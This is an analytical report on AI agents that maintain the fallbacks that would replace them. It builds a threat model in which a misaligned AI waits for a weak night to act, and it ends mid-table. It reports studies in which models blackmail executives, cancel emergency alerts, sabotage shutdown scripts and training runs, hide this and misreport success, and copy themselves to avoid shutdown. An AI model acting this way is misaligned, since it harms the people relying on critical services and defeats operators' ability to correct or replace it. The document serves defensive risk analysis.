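# AI systems that can observe the readiness of their own fallbacks

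## Fallbacks, readiness, and the AI that does the daily work

A fallback is the people, equipment and procedures that keep a service running when its AI is unavailable or its operators no longer trust the AI. Hospitals, power stations, water utilities and emergency services keep fallbacks, most of which predate AI. For example, a hospital can prepare for storms, fires and broken machines by training staff to chart on paper during a computer outage and installing a diesel generator to light its operating theatres. It would use the same fallbacks if its AI stopped working, or if staff had to switch the AI off because they suspected it of acting against them.

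An AI often helps maintain the fallback that would replace it. It draws up the staff roster, tracks repairs to the standby equipment and writes up the drills, so it may know better than any single employee which night the fallback would work badly. This raises the questions of how useful this knowledge would be to an AI with aims of its own, and whether an operator could keep it from the AI without giving up too much.

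### The parts of a fallback

A working fallback needs qualified people, standby equipment, written procedures and a means of communication. In 2016 CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, issued an emergency-preparedness rule that divides a hospital's duties in nearly the same way, with separate provisions for policies and procedures, a communication plan, training and testing, and emergency fuel and generator testing. CMS also asks for an "all hazards approach", in which one programme covers many kinds of emergency. A hospital planning for the loss of its AI can therefore build on the emergency programme it already has.

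The four parts depend on one another, so one missing part can make the other three nearly useless for a night. A generator is of little use if nobody on shift knows how to move the load onto it, and nurses who can chart on paper still need a way to reach the pharmacy.

Readiness is how well the fallback would work if the organisation needed it at a given moment. It changes all the time. It drops when a mechanic takes the generator out of service for an oil change, and recovers when the generator is back that evening. It drops again when the one nurse who remembers the last long computer outage goes on leave. Such changes affect small organisations most. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites a finding that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee.

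Readiness also decays over years, less noticeably. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that his jurisdiction had been ready for one incident only because someone had built the right capabilities long before. He said staff no longer trained on those capabilities as they once had, and the people who really understood them were from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago".

No gauge shows how ready the fallback is on a given night. A manager has to work it out from the roster, the maintenance tickets and the reports of past drills, all of which AI systems now help to write.

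### Three jobs with a view of the fallback

An embedded AI does part of an organisation's daily work, such as scheduling, record-keeping or monitoring. Three such jobs are directly relevant to readiness, and organisations have given AI part of each.

The first example is staff scheduling. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes Timpani, a platform that the American hospital chain built for its own nurses and launched at nine sites in 2023. Its schedule generator takes in thousands of inputs, including scheduling rules and each nurse's preferences and competencies, and runs through millions of possible schedules to find the best one for a unit. By April 2025 about 7,000 staff used the platform every day. They could see on their phones who was working with them, ask for days off and pick up extra shifts where a unit was short. Justice,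 in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, reports that the platform also forecasts how many staff a hospital will need and is used in nearly 80 hospitals. In Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role at the country's largest for-profit* (2025), the chain's finance chief put the number of hospitals at nearly 100 and admitted that getting people on the wards to change their habits had been hard.

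HCA built Timpani to fill shifts fairly, and at least one nursing director promised her staff that she would check its schedules herself. The data needed to make a fair roster would also show how many nurses with a given skill will be in the building at three o'clock on Sunday morning.

The second job AI does is helping to maintain equipment. In June 2025, Southern Nuclear, which runs nuclear plants in the American South, deployed an AI agent that searches the company's records of past operating experience. Maintenance teams use it to prepare work packages and troubleshoot faulty equipment, according to *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025). Burkett works in the company's communications department and the article has a promotional tone, but it is specific about what the agent does. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by ScottMadden, a consultancy that sells services in this market, lists more than 60 AI deployments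 at American nuclear operators, including condition monitoring and outage planning. ScottMadden also acknowledges that roughly 60% of them are in use with no measured benefit, and that the tools for predicting outage schedules are among the least mature.

Planned outages show that the same knowledge can be both useful and dangerous. When a nuclear plant shuts down for maintenance, its staff must fit 13,000 to 18,000 activities into two or three weeks. *Cost Savings and Capacity Factor Improvements via Outage Optimization* (Mandelli and Movassat, 2025) presents methods to "co-pilot" outage managers. These methods measure how resilient the schedule is and find its critical points, so that managers can send people there before a delay occurs. The same calculation also identifies where a delay would do the most harm.

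Some products monitor the standby equipment itself. iFactory's *Hospital Emergency Power* advertises a system that continuously monitors hospital generators, predicts deterioration six to eight weeks ahead with a score, and automatically writes the inspection records. This is marketing copy, so it is evidence only that such a product is for sale. If the system performed as advertised, it would detect a weak generator weeks before the weakness mattered, and it would also write the records inspectors use to judge that generator.

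The third job is planning and recording drills. In May 2026, staff at the University of Rochester's children's hospital gave a training session on AI for emergency preparedness. Their slides, *Smart Preparedness* (Fear, Maguda and Spirithes, 2026), cover using AI for scenarios, patient lists, exercise plans, and the after-action reports that record what went wrong and what the hospital will fix. One worked example is a prompt for a 30-minute active-shooter drill for new nurses, with objectives and debriefing questions. The presenters warn that AI lacks context and may produce unrealistic drafts, and they want experts to refine every one.

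It is uncertain how common this is. Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. Some of the emergency managers among them already used language models to write exercise scenarios and help with evaluation, a few through personal accounts that their employers had not approved. These managers made little use of more sophisticated AI. The researchers interviewed in RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026) found 1,179 AI products that could help with emergencies, but far fewer for preparedness than for response.

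Los Angeles County EMS Agency's *Family Reunification Center (FRC) Functional Exercise* (2026), a plan for an exercise involving the county's hospitals, gives the exercise date on its first page as Thursday, July 23, 2026. Whoever drafts such a plan knows when the organisation will be most alert. The matching report template, Los Angeles County EMS Agency's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan (AAR/IP)* (2026), sorts results by capability so that planners can follow trends across exercises. An AI that files a series of these reports has a history of what failed and how often, although drill reports can be false.

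An AI can also learn about readiness without holding any of these jobs, through AI-mediated channels. These are systems that carry information an AI can read, write or summarise, such as a shared calendar with a built-in assistant or an email account that offers summaries. Organisations do not always choose to have such channels. One participant in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops remarked that people woke up to find Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Gmail. A message from one technician to another about a broken radio may then pass through an AI that neither of them had in mind.

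None of the deployments above gives all three jobs to one system, which is the main reason not to overstate the present danger. Officials from every kind of jurisdiction complained to Greenberg and Anderson that their systems could not exchange data. A rostering tool from one supplier and a generator monitor from another each have only a fragment of the data. But operators regard this fragmentation as a nuisance and spend money to remove it. Several of the same officials hoped that AI would join their scattered systems into one, and Deloitte, the consultancy, presents as a model a health system that brought the records of more than 55,000 assets at 130 locations into a single real-time system. Deloitte does not mention AI in that case, but an AI given access to such a system would have the whole record at once.

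### What official guidance plans for

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The main official advice on putting AI into it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

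The agencies describe where AI is used in a plant with the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that ranks devices and networks from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

| Level | What sits there | Typical part for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Their data train predictive models and reveal deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
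| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs from pooled plant data and advise operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents streamline work; AI analyses plant data together with business data |

Predictive models are most common at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Information about the fallback is concentrated at the higher levels. An AI on the business network may be unable to open a valve but can still have information showing that the spare pump is in pieces and that the engineer who usually repairs it is on holiday.

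Most of the agencies' precautions limit what the AI can do. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, that a human should stay in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, and that data should flow out of the plant without giving the AI persistent access to it, which would open a path of attack. But they also advise operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties, because data could leak or designs could be stolen.

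The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need during an AI failure or an outage. They want operators to keep those skills in practice, for instance by training teams to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also want failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. The two recommendations belong together because switching to manual operation helps little if staff have forgotten how to run the plant.

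The agencies ask operators to prepare for failure of the AI system and for "malicious activity directed against an AI system". The guidance doesn't consider an AI that uses what it sees against its own operator. Two passages together nearly describe this case, but the guidance never connects them. In one, the agencies warn that pooling operational data creates a risk, because hostile actors could use the pool to aim their attacks better. In the other, they ask vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or "take inappropriate action".

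The omission does no harm for much of the table. A model that predicts bearing wear, for example, has no goals that the prediction could serve. The omission matters at levels 4 and 5, where the agencies place AI agents, which they define as software that can make decisions and take autonomous actions.

### Why it matters who picks the moment

Planning for an opponent differs from planning for faults because an opponent can choose when to act. Suppose a hospital's backup generator is out of service one day in thirty. A storm unrelated to the maintenance schedule has about a one in thirty chance of arriving on that day, and the hospital might reasonably accept that risk. An attacker who can read the schedule and is able to wait will always strike on the day the generator is out.

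Accidents and low readiness can share a cause. A heat wave can exhaust the staff and overload the generator in the same week that it brings down the grid. But the heat wave does not arrive because the generator is out of service, whereas an attacker can choose that moment for exactly that reason. It therefore makes sense to judge a fallback for accidents largely by how well it works on an ordinary day, and to give its worst day much more weight when an attacker can watch it and wait.

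Operators already know that a disgruntled engineer with the maintenance schedule is a more serious threat than a stranger without it. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its operators did not intend and would not accept, could pose the same kind of threat. Nothing published about Timpani or Southern Nuclear's agent suggests that either is misaligned, and a program that only optimises rosters is unlikely to work against its operators. The concern is about more general and more capable agents that take over the same work and gain access to the same records.

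### A hospital as a running example

A hypothetical hospital has 300 beds, two standby generators, a box of paper charts on every ward and a set of handheld radios. Its business network has one AI agent, which builds the nursing roster, opens and closes maintenance tickets, plans drills, files the reports afterwards and summarises staff email. The agent cannot start or stop a generator, and a nursing director must approve every roster it produces. This example combines work that the organisations described above still mostly keep in separate systems.

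On a Saturday night in August, the hospital's maintenance tickets show that the second generator needs a fuel pump, which is due on Tuesday. The roster shows that five of the six intensive care nurses joined after the last paper-charting drill, in February. The drill report records that the radios did not reach the basement pharmacy, and no later ticket mentions a repair.

The facilities manager knows about the pump, the nursing director knows that the unit is full of new staff, and the preparedness coordinator remembers the radios. None of them has reason to put the three facts together on a Saturday night, but the agent has all three on file. It also has the date of the next drill, which it scheduled for Thursday, two days after the pump arrives.

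## The argument that the AI's view of its fallback is dangerous, premise by premise

The hospital's agent has on file all three weaknesses of that Saturday night in August: the fuel pump, the new nurses and the radios. These facts are harmless if the agent only wants the roster filled. The argument that they are dangerous has five premises:

1. The AI has aims that a working fallback would frustrate.
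2. The AI sees the readiness of the fallback at least as well as its operators do.
3. Readiness varies enough to matter.
4. The AI can wait.
5. The AI can act while the fallback is weak.

If all five premises are true, the AI will tend to act when the fallback is at its weakest, and the hospital will get much less protection than the fallback's ordinary condition suggests. The argument depends on every premise, so an operator can defeat it by making any one of them false. An AI that could not wait, for instance, would probably have to act on a night when the pump was working.

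### Two earlier versions of the idea

Part of the argument appears in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supposed that training would sometimes produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do best by being useful and looking innocuous while people could still recover from a widespread failure of their automated systems. Once people could no longer recover, its incentives would change and it would stop behaving as intended. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably come in "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

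Christiano describes a cascade of failures in this passage, not a planned strike. A shock sends a few automated systems off course, their failures make the shock worse, and more systems follow. But a system whose behaviour changes once people cannot recover must have some way of telling whether they can. Christiano does not say how it would know. An AI that keeps the maintenance tickets would have at least part of that information.

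Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the condition in which such a failure is possible a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when an advanced AI has, or could get for itself, enough resources, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary fault, acts as the catalyst. They compare it to a bomb that is already wired and needs only to be ignited. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), people can bring the state about by giving an AI too much access, or the AI can bring it about by exploiting weaknesses to get more access than anyone intended.

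Stix and colleagues conclude that in this state "every deployment is a roll of the dice". The comparison suits faults, and an AI that turns hostile at a random time, but it fits badly if the AI can check whether its fallback is ready before it acts. Stix and colleagues do expect the risk to change over time, mainly because the AI's capabilities, permissions or deployment change, but they do not discuss short-term changes in the fallback, such as a fuel pump that fails on Thursday and works again on Tuesday. The five-premise argument adds an AI that watches such changes from day to day.

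### Whether an AI has aims that a fallback would frustrate

A good fallback lets people switch the AI off. If a hospital can run on paper tonight, its managers can shut the agent down tonight. Otherwise they will hesitate, and they may keep running a system they no longer trust. A working fallback therefore makes it harder to achieve any aim that requires the agent to stay in service.

People who rehearsed such a crisis wanted the same protection. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which current and former US officials and analysts faced a cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. Many participants wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and their discussions also pointed to a need for shutdown switches and manual backups.

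An AI that wants the hospital to run well, whatever its motive, has good reason to keep the generators in order. But the first premise is about an AI whose aims conflict with those of its operators. The best-known evidence that current models can behave like such an AI is a June 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Anthropic called the behaviour agentic misalignment. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, defined it in VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* as AI models independently choosing harmful actions to achieve their goals. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online* describes the main test, which was set in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The researchers gave the model access to the company's email, and it learned from separate messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was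 about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. They also told the model to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions, then recorded whether it threatened to expose the affair.

Anthropic ran such scenarios on 16 models, its own and those of five other developers. The table gives the rates for nine of these models, as listed in Dataconomy's *Anthropic finds AI models chose blackmail to survive* (2025) and Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*.

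| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

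Since Anthropic adapted the scenario for the last three models, their low rates are not strictly comparable with the others. The control condition is more informative. Every model refused to blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's direction, according to La Salle Falconer's *We taught AI to win at all costs* (2025). So the models did harm when their operators threatened to shut them down or opposed their goals, rather than seeking it out.

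In one variant, the model monitored emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which triggered an automatic call for help. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, the models cancelled the alert in about 60% of runs on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that the researchers themselves called the scenario "highly improbable". The variant is still unusually relevant to fallbacks because the alert was a safeguard that the AI was assigned to monitor, and many models cancelled it when someone needed it.

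News Ghana also reports shutdown tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Grok 4 did so in about 93% of runs. That fell to 72% when Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, but rose to 97% when that instruction was in the system prompt, where operators put standing instructions. The wording and placement of the instructions seem to matter a good deal, which a steady wish to stay on would not obviously explain.

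A model's behavior also depends on the choices open to it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment on ten models in which an escalation channel under outside control cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%. The high blackmail rates of 2025 were therefore partly due to scenarios that gave a model few acceptable ways to object.

### Newer models

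Since Claude Haiku 4.5, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026. In a longer account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the problem was that almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations. They think that when the model instead received tools and a dramatic plot, it did what its original training text suggested an AI would do in such a story. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

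Kutasov and colleagues caution that training a model on examples close to the test can lower the measured rate of misaligned behaviour while leaving the wider problem in place, which makes misalignment harder to detect. They first trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in their test, and misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour elsewhere. Two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had some training close to the test.

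Outside tests gave mixed results. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario and found no harmful action in 48 responses. That is a small sample for several models, and the length limit cut off some of the blackmail responses while the model was still refusing. The paper recommends testing with harder and less public scenarios. *TrustMI* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five of them never blackmailed when threatened with replacement, but Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 76% of runs. A hospital that buys an AI product may not know which model it uses, so the good record of the Claude models offers only limited reassurance.

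*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the 2025 study, tested models from six developers in new scenarios. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead had overruled it. The training run was due to start at 22:00.

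Gemini 3.1 Pro considered cancelling the run, but reasoned that the team would notice and restart it. "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," it wrote in its reasoning. It put a file of zeros where the training program would load its data, so that the run finished normally and changed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

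Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly. In a different scenario, an operator told Gemini to wind up its work before a shutdown. Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog, and when the operator objected, it made a secret copy elsewhere. An organisation that could manage without such an AI for a week would find it much easier to replace.

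### What staged scenarios can show

A staged scenario can prove that a model is able to do something and will sometimes choose to do it without being told. It can also isolate a cause, as Anthropic's control condition did. The rate at which a model misbehaves in these scenarios is much weaker evidence of what happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, and they warn readers not to rank models by the results.

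Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that models in the 2025 study blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real. Lynch and colleagues mention a later experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Its perfect score had apparently depended partly on recognising the test. But suspicion does not always improve behaviour. Gemini raised the possibility that it was in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment about as often in those runs as in the other eight.

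A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In 2026 Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, so this is poor evidence of hostile aims, but it does mean that an operator should not count on an AI to know when its actions are real.

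For the argument about fallbacks, the largest gap in these experiments is that the researchers chose when the model had to act. In the blackmail scenario, the shutdown was due that same afternoon, so the model had to act at once or accept it. No model in these tests could behave well for three weeks and then act on a night when the generator was out. The experiments support the first premise as a real possibility, especially where an operator is about to replace a model or has overruled it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model would wait for a better opportunity.

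All these tests are ways of judging an AI's aims from its behaviour. If operators could read the aims directly, they could refuse to use a hostile AI and would have no reason to hide the maintenance schedule from a harmless one. Researchers have made some progress towards this. For example, the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Lynch and colleagues mention depended on locating the model's internal representations of being tested. But finding one such representation falls far short of reading all of a model's aims, and these methods are not yet reliable enough to be an operator's main defence. Most hospitals also rent their AI from a supplier and could not look inside it even with good tools.

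### Whether the AI sees the fallback as well as its operators do

Christiano thought that AI systems would come to know more than people about the fields they work in. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pointed out that an AI will have seen far more data about its domain than any human has. In *What failure looks like*, he argued that any attempt to suppress influence-seeking systems depends on knowing something they don't. A hospital whose only complete record of its fallback is in the agent's files has lost that advantage, at least in theory.

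The experiments show that models can do the kind of reading this would take. To blackmail Johnson, a model had to connect a message about the shutdown with a message about an affair. Gemini's reason for avoiding open resistance was that the team would notice the cancelled run and restart it, which is a small assessment of how well people could undo what the AI did. But none of these studies gave a model a roster and a maintenance log and tested whether their contents affected when it acted. A direct test would keep the temptation the same and change only whether the files show a working backup.

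The second premise is doubtful in its strict form, because much of the information about readiness is never entered into a computer. A mechanic may know that the first generator starts only on the third try. A technician may have fixed the basement radios without opening a ticket, so the hospital's agent wrongly treats the pharmacy as still cut off. People who work in the building know many such things, but managers who read the agent's reports instead of walking round the building gradually lose that advantage.

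But the argument only requires that the AI can tell, better than chance, when the fallback is less ready than usual. The AI doesn't need to know exactly how ready it is, or to know more than the staff do. An imperfect maintenance log may be enough. Errors in the log still help the defender, since an AI that is unsure how ready the fallback is may hold back.

### Weak nights and the patience to use them

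Readiness clearly varies, but not all of the variation matters. The hospital has two generators so that it can lose one. If the first can power the operating theatres and intensive care on its own, the broken fuel pump changes little unless something else fails. The third premise is about nights when several weaknesses coincide and together make the service hard to keep running. Such nights are rarer than a list of open maintenance tickets would suggest, and they are hard for people to notice because each weakness belongs to a different department.

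Human attackers already pay attention to when their victims are short of staff. The best figures come from ransomware attacks, in which attackers break into a network, encrypt its files and demand payment. *They Come in the Night* (2020), based on the security company FireEye's own investigations, found that 76% of attackers started the encryption outside the victim's working hours (49% on weekday nights, early mornings or evenings, and 27% at weekends). Sophos, another security company, put the share at 83% in its 2025 *Active Adversary Report*.

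These figures are close to what random timing would produce. A working week from eight to six, Monday to Friday, covers 50 of the week's 168 hours, so attackers who struck at random would hit outside working hours about 70% of the time and at weekends about 29% of the time. FireEye's figures are 76% and 27%. Time zones make them harder to interpret, because a working day in Moscow covers much of the night in New York.

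Other evidence is more persuasive. FireEye found that at least three days passed between the break-in and the encryption in three-quarters of cases, so most attackers had some choice of when to strike. Several of the most damaging attacks of 2021 fell on or just before American holiday weekends: Colonial Pipeline before Mother's Day, the meat producer JBS at Memorial Day and the software company Kaseya at the Fourth of July. In a 2024 survey by Semperis, a security vendor, 86% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said one had come at a weekend or on a holiday. The share of attacks is probably lower, because some victims had suffered several. Anyone can pick a holiday weekend, but an embedded AI could also tell on which of those weekends the hospital was short of intensive care nurses.

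The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 is the clearest case of intruders attacking a fallback along with the service. Lee, Assante and Conway reconstructed it in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The intruders spent more than six months inside the networks of regional electricity distributors, learning how they worked. They then took over the operators' controls, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had also tampered with the backup power supplies, so control centres lost power while staff were trying to manage the blackout. They damaged the equipment staff needed to close the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not get through.

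The precedent supports part of the argument. The intruders had access and patience, and they understood that a blackout lasts longer if the people repairing it have no power either. But they attacked on a Wednesday afternoon, and nothing in the public record suggests that they waited for a day when the companies were weak. They had enough access to create the weakness themselves. The distributors recovered within hours because technicians could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, a part of the fallback that the intruders could not reach remotely.

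An embedded AI is better placed to wait than these intruders were. They risked discovery every day they spent inside the network, whereas the hospital's agent is supposed to be there. Its main deadline is its own replacement, since suppliers release new models every few months. The value of waiting depends on how often bad nights come, which the next section calculates.

One objection is that a plan that involves waiting requires a single AI that persists over time, and the hospital may not have one. Many products start a new copy of the model, or instance, for each task. The instance that books a drill on Monday may remember nothing by Friday, and the instance that reads the maintenance tickets may never communicate with the one that builds the roster.

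However, workplace records can serve as the AI's memory. In the sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues started Gemini from a simple prompt, and it learned its history from the team's messages, which included objections it had supposedly made earlier. Waiting also doesn't always require memory. Each instance could follow the same rule of checking the records and doing nothing unless the fallback is in poor shape that night. Copies of one model that read the same files may well reach the same conclusion without communicating.

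The objection is stronger on motive and consistency. An instance that cares only about finishing its present task gains nothing by leaving an opportunity to a later instance. A plan that runs over hundreds of sessions fails if a single instance acts too soon or tells someone. In 20 runs of the same scenario, Gemini interfered secretly 11 times, interfered openly eight times, and left the experiment alone once. A hospital agent this inconsistent would probably give itself away long before the bad night came. The fourth premise therefore looks weak for current models, but it will get stronger if future models are more consistent and have longer memories.

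### Enough power to act, but not too much

Most existing precautions, such as having the nursing director approve every roster, target the fifth premise, that the AI can act while its fallback is weak. These limits are valuable even if every other premise is true, because an AI gains little from knowing that its fallback is weak if it can't act on that knowledge.

But permissions do not prevent the AI from making the fallback necessary by ceasing to work. If the agent stopped answering at two o'clock on Sunday morning, or scrambled the records that the night staff rely on, the hospital would need its paper charts at once. The harm would depend on how much of the hospital's work passed through the agent. If it only built rosters, the staff could use last week's. If it also kept the medication lists and directed patients to beds, they would need the fallback running properly within minutes.

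Another objection is that an AI capable of defeating a hospital, let alone a society, would not need to wait for a fuel pump to break. This is true of a sufficiently powerful AI, while a very weak one would fail even when the hospital was most vulnerable. The argument concerns AIs between these extremes, which would probably fail against a fallback in good order but might succeed against one in poor order.

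There is some reason to expect AI systems to pass through that range before exceeding it. In a comment under his 2019 post, Christiano wrote that failure "should happen soon after it becomes possible", well before AI could beat a united humanity in open war. Carl Shulman agreed in a reply that a rogue AI could act earlier because humanity is not united. If they are right, the first AI able to do serious damage will be only slightly stronger than it needs to be, so the condition of its opponents' defences will matter a great deal to it.

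It is harder to say how long the range lasts. If AI capabilities rise quickly, one model may be too weak to threaten a large hospital, while its successor a year later could threaten it even when its fallback is ready. But the range covers different capability levels for different organisations. An AI that could not threaten a large hospital with two generators and regular drills might already threaten a rural clinic with one generator and a single experienced nurse, on a weekend when that nurse is away.

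## How much an attacker gains by seeing the state of the fallback

An AI that could defeat a rural clinic only while its one experienced nurse is away has to know when she is away. A watching attacker sees the state of the fallback (how ready it is now) before choosing when to act, while a blind attacker does not. An attacker may also know only the policy, or standing rule, such as how often the clinic tests its generator. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

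The numbers below are round figures for a hypothetical hospital. We assume at first that an attack succeeds if the fallback is down and fails if the fallback works.

### Knowing only the test dates

A hospital's standby generator is usually switched off, so if its starter battery dies, staff may not find out until the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, call this unknown unavailability, as opposed to known unavailability, when staff are aware that the equipment is out for repair or a scheduled test.

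Suppose hidden faults arrive at a constant rate of λ per month, and a test every T months finds and repairs any fault at once. The generator certainly works just after a test. The chance that it is still free of faults t months later is e^(−λt), so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). That chance climbs until the next test and then drops back to zero. A blind attacker strikes at a random point between tests, so its chance of success is the average over the whole interval:

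average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, an attacker that doesn't know the test dates succeeds with probability of about λT/2. An attacker that knows the dates strikes just before a test and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−λT), or about λT. With λ = 0.02 and T = 12, these probabilities are 0.11 and 0.21 respectively.

Knowing the test dates therefore about doubles the attacker's chance, and under these assumptions it can never more than double it. The ratio gets closer to two as faults get rarer. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with two dangerous hidden failures per million hours and one test a year. Its average unavailability is 0.0087, and this rises to 0.0174 just before the test.

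Engineers usually quote only the average share of time that the equipment is down. Zio (2024), whose lecture slides on availability use the same assumptions, warns that this average is not a probability. Because it averages over time, it understates the danger from anyone who has the test calendar.

Real tests take time and are imperfect. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list ways a test can do harm: it may take the equipment completely out of service, wear it out or use up its fuel, and staff may put it back incorrectly afterwards. An attacker who can see the test calendar therefore has a second date to consider, the day of the test itself, although a mechanic will be at the generator that day.

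An attacker can estimate λ without inside access. Idaho National Laboratory publishes failure and maintenance figures for the emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants, using data up to 2022. But outsiders cannot look up whether a particular generator is currently working.

### Seeing which day the fallback is down

Suppose the fallback is down each day with probability q, independently of other days. A blind attacker picks a day and succeeds with probability q. A watching attacker that can wait n days fails only if the fallback works on all of them, which has probability (1 − q)^n, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

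With q = 0.02 and n = 90, the blind attacker succeeds with probability 0.02 and the watching attacker with probability 0.84, which is about 42 times as high. The hospital is the same in both cases, and its fallback works 98% of the time. The watching attacker has an even chance of finding a weak day within 35 days.

This is a far bigger gain than the calendar gave, because a calendar shows only when a fault is more likely. But the calculation applies only to weaknesses the AI can see, such as a fuel pump with an open repair ticket or a nurse on leave. If nobody has noticed the dead starter battery, the AI has no record of it and has to rely on the test dates. Sensors that find hidden faults sooner would reduce how long those faults last, but would also make them visible to the AI.

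Assuming that days are independent overstates the watching attacker's chance. A pump that fails on Thursday is usually still broken on Friday, so weak days come in spells. If a spell lasts five days on average and the fallback remains down 2% of the time, a new spell begins only about once every 250 days. The watching attacker's chance over 90 days then falls from 0.84 to about 0.32, which is still 16 times the blind attacker's chance.

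It is also too simple to assume that an attack always succeeds against a weak fallback and always fails against a ready one. Suppose an attack works half the time against a weak fallback and 5% of the time against a ready one. The blind attacker then succeeds with probability 0.059. If the fallback's state is again independent from day to day, a watching attacker that strikes on the ninetieth day if no weak day has come succeeds with probability 0.43. Its advantage shrinks from a factor of 42 to a factor of seven, and it would shrink further if the AI sometimes mistook a ready fallback for a weak one.

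### Several fallbacks and common-cause failure

If each of the hospital's two generators is down on 2% of days, independently of the other, both are down on 0.04% of days. The table shows the effect on an attacker that needs every fallback to be down at once. The last column adds a common-cause failure, one event that disables several fallbacks, on 0.2% of days.

| Fallbacks | Blind attacker | Watching for 90 days | Watching for 90 days, with a common cause |
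|---|---|---|---|
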